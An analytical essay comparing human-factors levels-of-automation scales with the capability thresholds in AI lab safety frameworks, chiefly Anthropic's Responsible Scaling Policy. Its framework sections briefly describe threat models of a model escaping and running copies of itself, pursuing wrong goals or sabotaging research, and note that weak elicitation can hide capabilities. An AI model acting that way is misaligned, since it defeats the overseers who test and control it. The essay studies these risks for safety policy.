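# Levels of automation in human factors and autonomy thresholds in AI lab safety frameworks: a comparison

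## What the two kinds of scale rank, and what would validate them

Human factors is the study of how well people and equipment work together. Since 1978, its researchers have ranked automated systems by how much of a task's deciding and acting is left to a person. Since 2023, AI companies have published a different kind of ranking in policies they call safety frameworks. These describe what a model could do with little human help, and attach safeguards to each step up. People use the word "autonomy" for both, but the two scales rank different things. A human factors level describes how a particular system splits one function between a person and a machine, while a safety framework's threshold describes a model, regardless of who uses it or how closely they watch it.

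### Automation, and the person who supervises it

*Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2003 design standard, defines automation as a device or system doing independently what a person used to do. An autopilot is a common example. The usual kind in light aircraft controls pitch (nose up or down) and roll (the tilt of the wings). According to the FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots, it can hold a heading and an altitude, or use the navigation system to fly a programmed course. The pilot no longer moves the controls, but an FAA notice in the Federal Register (1999) cites guidance that at least one pilot should monitor the aeroplane and its autopilot at all times. The notice adds that the agency expected crews to notice unsafe flying and correct it promptly.

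Function allocation is the human factors term for deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines, such as having a machine hold a plane's altitude while the pilot watches. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, trace the idea to a 1951 list by the psychologist Paul Fitts of what people do better and what machines do better, which led to many similar lists. Such a list fixes the division once, at the design stage. Later work turned to adaptive automation, in which tasks pass back and forth during operation, for example when the person has too much to do. At a 1998 meeting of the field's main society, experts still disagreed about whether anyone could prescribe an allocation rationally. Hancock and his co-authors think research since then has clearly shown that it can be done, though several of them built the adaptive methods they have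 in mind, and they describe part of that work as still controversial.

Under the FAA standard's allocation rules, designers should automate only what machines do well and leave to the user any task that demands flexibility in unpredictable surroundings. For riskier and more uncertain tasks, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option. Applying that limit requires a scale of automation, so the standard includes a ten-step list. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) likewise offers its model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It also warns that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

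Automation usually changes the work into supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors while a machine acts. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain the term by analogy with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense of the term, the computer closes the control loop itself. With only blanket authorisation from the person, it senses what is happening, acts, senses the result and adjusts. A broader sense includes computers that translate a command into detailed actions without reacting to the results, or that condense data for display. The supervisor sees and acts only through the computer, and so may be unable to tell which kind it is.

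The supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene if necessary, and learn from the experience. A pilot, for example, chooses a route, enters it, watches the instruments, takes the controls when something goes wrong, and plans the next flight better. (Sheridan's short essay *Automation* counts diagnosing the problem as a separate step.) The layers between person and process save effort on an ordinary day, but in an emergency they can hide what the lower levels are doing when the supervisor most needs to know. Sheridan and Hennessy add that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is.

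Being able to do something is also separate from having authority over it, meaning the right to decide, approve, veto or stop an action. Under the FAA standard, the user must stay in command, because the user is responsible for the task and because automation fails. Automation should not be able to block the user's actions with no means of override, except only when a person has too little time to decide.

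### Agents and permission settings

An autopilot's designers know in advance what it will do, but a general-purpose agent, an AI system that pursues open-ended tasks with tools, chooses its own intermediate steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The agent has a web browser, a code interpreter and a document editor. It must decide which reports to open, which figures to trust and when it has read enough, so there is no short list of functions to allocate before it starts.

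Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent and adopts a practical one, an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. The older word "automation" fits such systems loosely. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz (2021) describe a common contrast between automation and autonomy, in which automation refers roughly to fixed patterns of action that a machine carries out whether or not they have the desired effect. They report that definitions of "autonomy" over thirty years have ranged from formal conditions to philosophical ideas of self-government.

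A permission setting usually determines which actions an agent may take without asking. By default, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve each action by hand. They can switch to automatic approval and still interrupt the agent. This switch does not change the model, but it changes the user's job from approving steps to monitoring and intervening, a role that a supervisory control researcher would have recognised in 1984.

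How much an agent should be permitted to do depends on what its actions affect. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, compares an agent that commits changes to a source-code repository with one that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. People can undo the changes to the repository, but they may not be able to undo the effects of the commands.

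### Safety frameworks and elicitation

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking what its models can do to tests and safeguards. In their 2026 analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund credit Anthropic with the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, and count 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. The central element of a framework is the capability threshold, a described ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons trigger access limits, security controls, and classifiers that guard the model's use.

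Other thresholds trigger less definite responses. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and turned some of the stronger protections into recommendations for the whole industry. At its threshold for automated AI research, the company now commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a public roadmap, which it describes as not binding. Crossing a threshold can therefore trigger anything from a specific set of safeguards to a commitment to work toward nonbinding goals.

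Because a threshold concerns ability, testers have to try to bring out what the model can do, which is called elicitation. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may mean either that the model can't do the task or that the testers gave it a clumsy prompt, the wrong tools, too few attempts or too little computing time, in which case a determined user would get further. Human factors researchers seldom face this problem when they assign a level, since they can usually tell from a system's design how the work is divided, but they face another form of it when they want to know what the human can do.

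Weak elicitation would also suit a developer that did not want to cross a threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic said it rewrote its policy partly because the old one gave it a motive not to declare that it had reached higher thresholds, which would trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

### Able, allowed, and acting alone

Suppose someone asks how autonomous an autopilot is. It may be able to fly the approach to a runway. The airline may allow pilots to use it that way only in certain conditions. On a given afternoon, the pilot may fly the approach by hand. Each of these facts is a reasonable answer to the question, and one can change without the others changing.

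Writers on AI agents have started to distinguish these senses. Zheng and colleagues give every agent two ratings, one for its technical capability and one for what the organisation authorises it to do. They compare this to employment, where a person may be able to do a job but still need approval first. Capability sets only an upper bound on permission, so a very capable agent may be allowed to do little. Feng and colleagues likewise treat autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make separately from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from "agency", the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which grows with the tools available. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background has high autonomy and low agency.

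Their definition of autonomy, the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, still omits how involved users are in practice. A designer can require approval for every action, but a tired user can click "yes" each time without reading, leaving the agent to decide alone. Only a record of what people and agents did would reveal this, and even a log of approvals might show nothing wrong.

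The evaluation organisation METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the median stretch of work before the agent stopped lasted about 45 seconds, and only one stretch in a thousand exceeded roughly 42 minutes. Anthropic compares these figures and concludes that people grant models less latitude than the models can handle. That may be right, but the gap between the two figures is a poor measure of it, as the company partly concedes. METR's figure is the time a human would need for the tasks in an idealised test, without interruptions or real stakes, while the 42 minutes is the agent's own running time on whatever users requested.

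Capability thresholds rank what a model can do, while levels of automation rank how a design divides a function between people and machine. That division covers what the machine is allowed to do and, if people use the system as its designers intended, what it does without them. The two kinds of ranking are often confused. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. One scale it reproduces defines "high autonomy" partly by what a system can do independently and partly by when its principal keeps oversight. A capable agent under close supervision has no obvious place on such a scale.

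### Testing a scale

One way to test a scale is to have two people rank the same forty systems independently and compare the results. If their ranks often differ, a rank reflects the rater as much as the system. One of Zheng and colleagues' design principles is that different reviewers should reach consistent conclusions about similar systems, but their own examples suggest that this is hard. They put market forecasting at the lowest capability level if it uses only a time-series model, and list market-forecasting agents one level up. A reviewer has to look inside the forecaster to tell which level applies, which is in tension with another of their principles, that levels should rest on externally observable behaviour.

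Raw agreement can also flatter a scale. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to fall within the lowest three of their five permission levels, and two raters guessing evenly among three ranks would match a third of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of systems on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If pₑ is one third, 70% agreement gives a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The equivalent test for a safety framework would be to give two teams the same model and ask each whether the model has crossed the threshold.

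Raters can agree on a scale that measures something trivial, like the number of buttons on an autopilot's panel, so a rank should also predict something that people care about, such as human performance, errors or harm. Human factors has a clear candidate prediction, which Wickens describes in Hancock and colleagues. A higher degree of automation (more machine authority, or automation of later stages such as choosing and carrying out actions) should improve routine performance and lower workload, but leave the person less aware of the situation and slower or clumsier when the automation fails. Wickens calls this model elegant and perhaps too simple, since he and his co-authors had found in 2010 that more automation did not necessarily worsen performance when the automation failed. Good displays and training may break the link between more automation and worse performance during failures.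 If they do, the rank predicts little unless one also knows what the operator can see and has practised. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with David Kaber, agree with him that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

Checking predictions against working systems has long been difficult. Sheridan and Hennessy reported in 1984 that the field had no established protocol for it. Researchers could watch real operations without experimental control, pay for large simulations, or run small laboratory tasks and risk missing the conditions that matter. Safety frameworks add a complication because the developer responds to the rank. If a model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards, and no catastrophe follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the threshold may have been much too low and the model never dangerous. The lack of a catastrophe is consistent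 with both explanations, so the evidence has to come from narrower predictions, such as that a model which passes a test can do the same thing in realistic conditions.

A scale could pass on both counts and still not help the person choosing. The remaining test is to compare the decisions people make using the scale with those they would have made without it. Zheng and colleagues demonstrate their method on a data engineering agent used in their company, a highly capable system that they deliberately held to a lower level of permission. This shows that an organisation can carry out the procedure, but not that it would have chosen worse otherwise. A scale can even make decisions worse, because the incentive that Anthropic described would distort a company's decisions however accurately the thresholds tracked danger.

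Whether a scale improves decisions depends on whose decisions it is meant to inform. Human factors scales serve system design, so they should be judged by whether they help a designer divide work in a way that is workable for people, including when the machine fails. They don't need to predict whether a model could help build a weapon. Safety frameworks serve risk management, so a framework that helps a company decide when to tighten security fulfills much of its purpose, even if it is useless for designing an approval screen. That purpose is widening, though. Williams and Freund note that the frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, and a regulator who relies on a company's threshold needs it to remain reliable when someone outside the company does the rating.

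## The human factors scales, from undersea robots to driving

### Fitts's list and Bright's factory levels

Fitts's 1951 list comes from a report on future air traffic control that he wrote with nine co-authors. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the original in full. The list gives people six advantages: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, remembering large amounts of information for long periods, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. It gives machines five: responding quickly and applying great force precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

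Taken literally, the list is a rule for dividing work: automate whatever the machine does better and give people the rest. The report that introduced it compared people only with "present-day machines", said that the abilities of later machines could not be foreseen, and accepted that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might also affect the choice. One human strength on the list, memory for large amounts of information, would be hard to defend now. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory that explains how people have already divided work, but say that engineers should not use it to make decisions. The list assigns each function entirely to a person or a machine, so it has no entry for a job in which the machine proposes and the person decides. Critics have pointed out that it also ignores jobs that both do well or that neither does.

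In 1958 James Bright, a Harvard business professor, ranked factory machines on a scale of seventeen levels of mechanisation that begins with the bare hand. *Viewpoint* (2018), an article on AI and labour, reproduces levels 5 to 17 and lists three more above them. At level 5 a power tool repeats one fixed cycle. At level 9 the machine measures the work. At level 12 it changes its speed, position or direction according to the measurement, and at level 17 it anticipates what the work will need and adjusts in advance. Above the lowest few levels, a manager could rank a machine without knowing what its operator did. In that respect Bright's scale resembles a lab's capability thresholds more than the human factors levels that came later.

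### Ten levels for an undersea robot

Most later scales start from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Divers were reaching depths where they could no longer work safely, and nobody could yet build a robot that handled unfamiliar jobs by itself, so the practical course was to have a computer help the remote operator.

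In an example from Sheridan's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator taught a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt. The operator recorded the nut's position, entered commands to grip, turn and pull, and set a force limit. If the arm met resistance above the limit when it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt, so the program went back to turning. The operator could run the program with a button and take over at any time by pulling the control stick. The operator had made every choice in advance, including the rule for when to stop turning, and the computer carried out the steps.

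Sheridan and Verplank ranked ten ways of dividing a job like this. In 2000, Parasuraman and colleagues published a shorter version, which most people now quote. The table paraphrases both.

| Level | 1978 version | 2000 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to the point of handing the job to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
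| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person may ignore | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts |
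| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked | The computer acts and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person if it decides that the person should know | The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to |
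| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job, and if it does, whether to tell the person | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The 1978 table also lists the steps behind each level, which are getting the options, selecting one, approving it, starting the action and reporting what happened, and assigns them to the person or the computer. At level 5, for example, the computer gets the options and selects one, the person approves it, and the computer starts the action. The 2000 version describes each level in one line, without the steps.

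The two versions differ most at the lowest levels. The nut program is at level 1 in the 1978 version, because the person makes all the decisions and the computer carries them out. In the 2000 version, level 1 means the computer gives no help at all, so the program doesn't fit there. It doesn't fit the higher levels either, because the computer suggests nothing. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), a case study of software that extracts information, describes the lowest levels as Sheridan and Verplank did but adapts its table from the 2000 paper. People often treat the two versions as one scale, although a system's level can depend on which one the rater uses. A navigation app that shows three routes and recommends one is at level 3 in the older version and somewhere between levels 3 and 4 in the newer one.

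Two other changes in wording affect how much control the person has. At level 6, the person has "plenty of time" to stop the action in the 1978 scale, but a limited time to veto it in the 2000 scale. Four seconds might satisfy the 2000 wording, but would hardly be plenty. At level 10, the computer in the 1978 scale decides whether the job should be done at all, which is a larger power than ignoring the person while doing it, as in the 2000 scale.

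Both versions combine who decides and what the person is told in a single ranking. Up to level 6, the ranking mostly follows who selects, approves and starts the action. At levels 7, 8 and 9, the computer decides the same things and only its reporting changes. For example, a program that deletes old files without asking is at level 7 if it reports every deletion and at level 8 if it only keeps a log that the user can look up, although it has the same power over the files in both cases. Below level 7, the quality of the information hardly affects the ranking. A program that just asks "Proceed?" and one that explains which files it will delete and why are both at level 5.

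Some later researchers have in effect stopped separating levels by what the computer reports. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a 2022 grouping in which levels 1 to 4 count as no autonomy, 5 and 6 as partial autonomy, and 7 to 10 as high autonomy. The boundaries fall where the person's part in starting the action changes, so levels 7 to 10, which differ mainly in reporting, become a single category.

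It is also unclear how many of the ten levels designers need. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the 2000 version to systems in which people and software explore data together, and found only five levels in use, the highest being level 7. The upper levels may be more common in other fields, since designers in this one want the analyst involved. The review also found a system that a single number doesn't describe well, because its modules were at different levels, including one that suggested only a single next step.

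Sheridan had already distinguished advice from control in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984), which likens an advisory computer to an organisation's research staff and a computer that controls equipment to its production staff. An organisation can be strong in one and weak in the other. The ten levels put advice at the bottom and control at the top, as if the two differed only in degree.

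### A level for each of four stages

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the function into four stages that a machine could take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They based these stages on a simplified account of how people handle information. Each stage gets its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has a profile of four levels.

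The ten-level list fits only the choosing stage well, and the paper describes levels for the other stages more loosely. In information gathering, a low level of automation might point a sensor, a middle level might highlight the important items, and a high level might hide the rest from the operator. In analysis, a low level might extend a trend into the future, and a high level might combine many variables into a single value.

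The designer then works through the following steps:

1. Identify which of the four stages a machine could take over.
2. Propose a level for each.
3. Check the proposal against the primary criteria, which concern human performance. Would the design overload people or leave them with too little to do? Would they lose track of the situation, trust the machine too much, or forget how to do the job?
4. Revise the levels, then check them against secondary criteria such as how reliable the machine is and what its errors would cost.
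5. Revise again, and repeat until the profile holds up.

As an example, consider an aid for air traffic controllers that warns them when two aircraft are going to come too close. One possible profile is:

| Stage | What the aid does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collects radar positions and flight plans for every aircraft in the area | High |
| Analysing it | Projects the flight paths forward and flags any two aircraft that will pass within five nautical miles of each other at the same altitude | High |
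| Choosing an action | Suggests one change of altitude or heading, which the controller may reject | Low to middle (level 4 in the 2000 version) |
| Carrying it out | Nothing: the controller radios the instruction to the pilot | Manual |

Workload is the main reason to automate the analysis. With n aircraft there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so twenty aircraft make 190 pairs, and a controller can't keep recalculating all of them. The case for automating the choice is weaker, because there are fewer choices to make and making them gives the controller a reason to keep following the traffic. If the aid chose and sent every instruction, the controller might lose track of the traffic and gradually lose the skill of separating aircraft unaided.

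An invented example puts numbers on the secondary criteria and shows why the paper considers human performance first. Suppose the aid suggests 400 manoeuvres a day across a country, and one in 200 would create a new conflict. If the aid acted alone, two bad suggestions a day would reach the pilots. If controllers caught nine out of ten, one would get through about every five days. But if controllers had come to trust the aid and caught only half, one would get through every day. A designer might assume that controllers will catch 90% of bad suggestions, but the design itself may make that assumption false.

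Parasuraman and colleagues recommend a broadly similar profile for future air traffic control, with a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information if the machine is reliable enough, and a low level for choosing actions when the risk is high. They call their model an objective basis for design, which seems too strong. The criteria list what a designer should consider but give no way to weigh, say, a lower workload against a loss of skill, so two competent designers could follow all the steps and choose different levels.

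Later work filled in some of the missing definitions. *INSYTE*, a classification framework for AI systems by Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, reports that the European air traffic research programme SESAR gave each stage its own numbered levels, with five for gathering information, five for analysis, six for choosing an action and eight for carrying it out. A rater therefore no longer has to apply levels written for decisions to a radar display.

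Profiles are harder to rank than single levels. If one system is at least as automated as another at every stage, and more automated at one, it clearly has the higher degree of automation. The rule that later stages count for more does not settle all the remaining cases. For example, one conflict aid might do all the gathering and analysis but never suggest anything, while another might gather little information but choose and send instructions in a few simple cases. Calling the second aid more automated requires a judgement about how much the later stages should count.

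### Endsley and Kaber's ten combinations

Designers had usually given a whole task to either the person or the machine. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber explored levels in between as a way to keep operators involved. They designed their taxonomy for work such as flying, air traffic control and remote manipulation, where an operator has several competing goals and little time.

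It divides a task into four roles: monitoring the state of the system, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. Each role belongs to the person, the computer or both.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
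| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

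The nut program fits level 3 of this taxonomy, batch processing, because the person generates and selects the whole plan and the computer carries it out. The taxonomy also separates generating options from selecting one, while the 2000 model combines them in its choosing stage. But the taxonomy groups gathering and analysing information under monitoring, a role the person and the computer share at eight of the ten levels. It would therefore be a poor tool for comparing two radar displays.

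Four roles with three possible holders allow 3⁴ = 81 combinations, of which the taxonomy names ten. Work doesn't shift steadily to the computer as the levels rise. Between levels 6 and 7, the computer takes over generating the options, but the person regains sole charge of selecting one. Between levels 7 and 8, the reverse happens. Someone who cares most about who makes the final choice could reasonably swap levels 6 and 7. The level numbers are best read as names for particular combinations, ordered partly by Endsley and Kaber's judgement.

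### The SAE driving levels

The best-known scale today is for road vehicles. SAE International, an engineering standards body, first published its J3016 standard in 2014 and has revised it several times. The standard defines six levels, numbered 0 to 5, and depends on three concepts.

The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and route. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed a feature, such as motorways in daylight and dry weather. Fallback is the response needed when the system fails or leaves those conditions, which is either to take over the driving or to bring the car to a stable stop that keeps the risk of a crash low.

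| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1 | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | User, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Any road conditions a human driver could manage |

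A feature that drives in motorway traffic jams is level 2 if the driver must keep watching the road, however smoothly it steers. It is level 3 if the driver may look away but must be ready to respond. If snow starts and the feature can no longer operate, a level 3 car asks the driver to take over, while a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe stop even if nobody responds. A level 4 feature may still work only on that motorway, because only level 5 has no designed limits on where and when the system can drive.

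Levels apply to individual features, so one car can have a level 2 motorway system and a level 4 parking system. A feature's level depends on the role the manufacturer intended for the user, so a level 2 feature remains level 2 even if the driver falls asleep and the car gets home safely. Under the standard, a higher number does not imply greater merit or sophistication.

The levels don't describe how a person and a system work together at the controls. Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report distinguished "sharing" control, in which the two work on the same task at the same time, from "trading" control, in which they work on it at different times. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) applies the distinction to cars. A driver whose steering wheel pushes gently toward the middle of the lane is sharing control. A driver who uses adaptive cruise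 control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, has traded away control of speed. J3016 treats both as a system doing part of the driving, though the driver's hands are busy in the first case and the driver's foot is idle in the second. The paper treats level 3 as traded control, since the driver takes back the whole task when the system issues a takeover request.

The levels also leave out how difficult the driving is. A shuttle on one quiet private road and a robotaxi in a crowded city can both be level 4, because the level depends on whether a feature's conditions are limited, not on how demanding they are. Porter and colleagues describe ALFUS, a framework for unmanned systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsored in 2005, as separately rating mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from a human operator. The shuttle and the robotaxi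 would get similar ratings for independence but very different ones for environment.

Level numbers also mean different things in different industries. Porter and colleagues note that a level 3 car has a human as fallback, while on one maritime scale a level 3 ship does not. Even within the car industry, some companies use labels such as "Level 2+", partly because of regulatory uncertainty about how to define level 3. A British minister told Parliament that the SAE levels were not precise enough for a technical standard, although some US states have written them into law.

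Human factors researchers have a more basic complaint, that a driving level describes the driver's duties but gives little indication of whether drivers can perform them. In a set of slides, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019), Kaber proposed adding accounts of how people respond at each level, using SAE's 2014 scale as his example. Sheridan went further, writing in 2018 that levels of automation were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020). He gave the US road safety agency's vehicle categories as an example of levels that did not suit their setting.

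### Who has authority on each scale

Fitts and Bright compared abilities, so their lists don't cover authority. In Sheridan and Verplank's list, the person has the right to approve an action at level 5 and to stop it at level 6. From level 7 upward, the list covers only what the machine tells the person about the action, not whether the person can interrupt it. A level 7 machine might let the person take over in the middle of a program, as the operator of the mechanical arm could by seizing the control stick, or it might have no stop button.

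The four-stage model makes it easier to notice that automation can also control what people see. Suppose controllers must approve every manoeuvre, but the aid filters the radar picture and hides an aircraft it has wrongly classed as irrelevant. The controllers have the final say, but they don't know there is a decision to make about that aircraft. A designer who looked only at the choosing stage would miss this and conclude that people were in charge.

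Endsley and Kaber's taxonomy is the most explicit about intervention. The person can step in at level 9 but not at level 10. At level 7, the "rigid system", the person makes the final choice, but only among options the computer has generated. This gives the person little control if all the options are bad.

The levels of driving automation differ in how quickly the driver can take back control, which popular descriptions usually omit. Up to level 3, the system must disengage immediately when the driver asks. At levels 4 and 5, J3016 allows it to delay, for instance because handing over in the middle of a manoeuvre would be dangerous. Even at level 0, automatic emergency braking can stop the car against the driver's wishes. This doesn't raise the car's level because the braking is momentary, and the standard counts only systems that do part of the driving on a sustained basis. A driver at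 level 0 may therefore briefly have less authority than a driver at level 2 has for most of a journey.

None of these ranks measures how well the machine does its job. Parasuraman and colleagues treat reliability as a reason for choosing a level, not as part of the level itself. A rank also doesn't show who may change it. In some cars the driver hands over control with a button, while other systems switch themselves on. Leaving these things out keeps the scales short enough to use in conversation, and researchers still want to use them that way. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels of automation as part of a shared language for design teams.

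The scales also apply only after someone has chosen the task, such as holding an altitude, keeping aircraft apart or driving to a certain address. J3016 excludes the choice of destination from the driving task. Level 10 of the 1978 list comes closest to including such choices, because the computer decides whether to do the task, but someone else still decides what the task is.

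## The autonomy thresholds in lab safety frameworks

A designer who uses a human factors scale starts with a task and divides it, whereas AI companies start their safety frameworks with a harm. They describe how a model could contribute to that harm (a threat model), and then the ability the model would need. In 2023, when the first frameworks appeared, the typical worry about autonomy was a model that escaped and kept itself running. The companies have since turned most of their attention to models that do AI research, because AI might then improve faster than people could check it.

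### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, on the biosafety levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, ASL-1 was for systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, and ASL-2 was for the language models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities. A model would reach ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely or showed low-level autonomous abilities. Anthropic left the definition of ASL-4 for later. Each level applied to both a model and its safeguards, so an ASL-3 model needed ASL-3 safeguards.

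Anthropic used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for, roughly, a model's ability to acquire money and computing power, run more copies of itself and cope with obstacles without human help. The first tests were placeholders, with a benchmark of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, according to the company's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, the company would test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but would no longer have to apply them automatically. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had chosen the original threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that these abilities did not justify ASL-3 protections. The October 2024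 revision also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the new threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently developers use it. If a model crossed AI R&D-4, the company had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them. A model could cross the lower threshold and leave the pace of research almost unchanged if the lab was short of computing power rather than junior staff.

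Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the whole scheme.

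### Arguments instead of levels

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps the design of the February rewrite. A table lists the thresholds, what the company plans to do at each, and what it thinks every developer should do. It now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that a particular harm will not happen, for instance that terrorists will not become much more likely to succeed by using the model or stealing it, rather than starting from a list of controls, as before. The company now uses the ASL labels only for protections it already has.

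Anthropic found lists of controls for future models too rigid, which is plausible because nobody can know years ahead which controls will matter. But an outsider with access can check whether a company follows a list, for example whether it requires two people to authorise access to a model's weights. Deciding whether an argument is good enough takes judgment. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly over what counts as good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

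For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to develop and release a model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. The thresholds do not specify who may approve or stop a model's individual actions once a customer is using it, which is the main concern of the human factors scales.

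The rewrite also removed the threshold for entry-level research, just as Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached it. The remaining research threshold is much higher, and Anthropic says it may be sensible to add thresholds that come earlier or are easier to measure.

### Replacing the researchers or doubling the pace

Anthropic considers the automated-research threshold crossed if its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Suppose those employees cost $1 billion a year. A model that could do all their work for $4 billion a year would count, but one that cost $6 billion would not. The threshold can be crossed before the company replaces anyone. A model that could do the work of 95% of the researchers, but still needed a few people to choose what to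 study, would not cross it.

The company also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress dramatically accelerates, probably because of automated research. By this it means double the rate of progress, or as much progress in one year as one would otherwise see in two. In its example, computing power triples in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold:

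3 × 3 = 9

A second ordinary year multiplies the result by nine again:

9 × 9 = 81

A lab that normally achieves a ninefold increase in effective scale each year would therefore need about an 81-fold increase in a single year. Doubling the annual multiplier to 18 would not be enough, because that equals only about 1.3 years of ordinary progress. In general, if a normal year multiplies effective scale by g, a year at double the rate multiplies it by g².

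Automated researchers might improve algorithms quickly, but new chip factories and power stations take years to build. If computing power still only tripled in the example, algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 81 ÷ 3 = 27. Since 27 = 3³, that means three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic cautions that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the progress.

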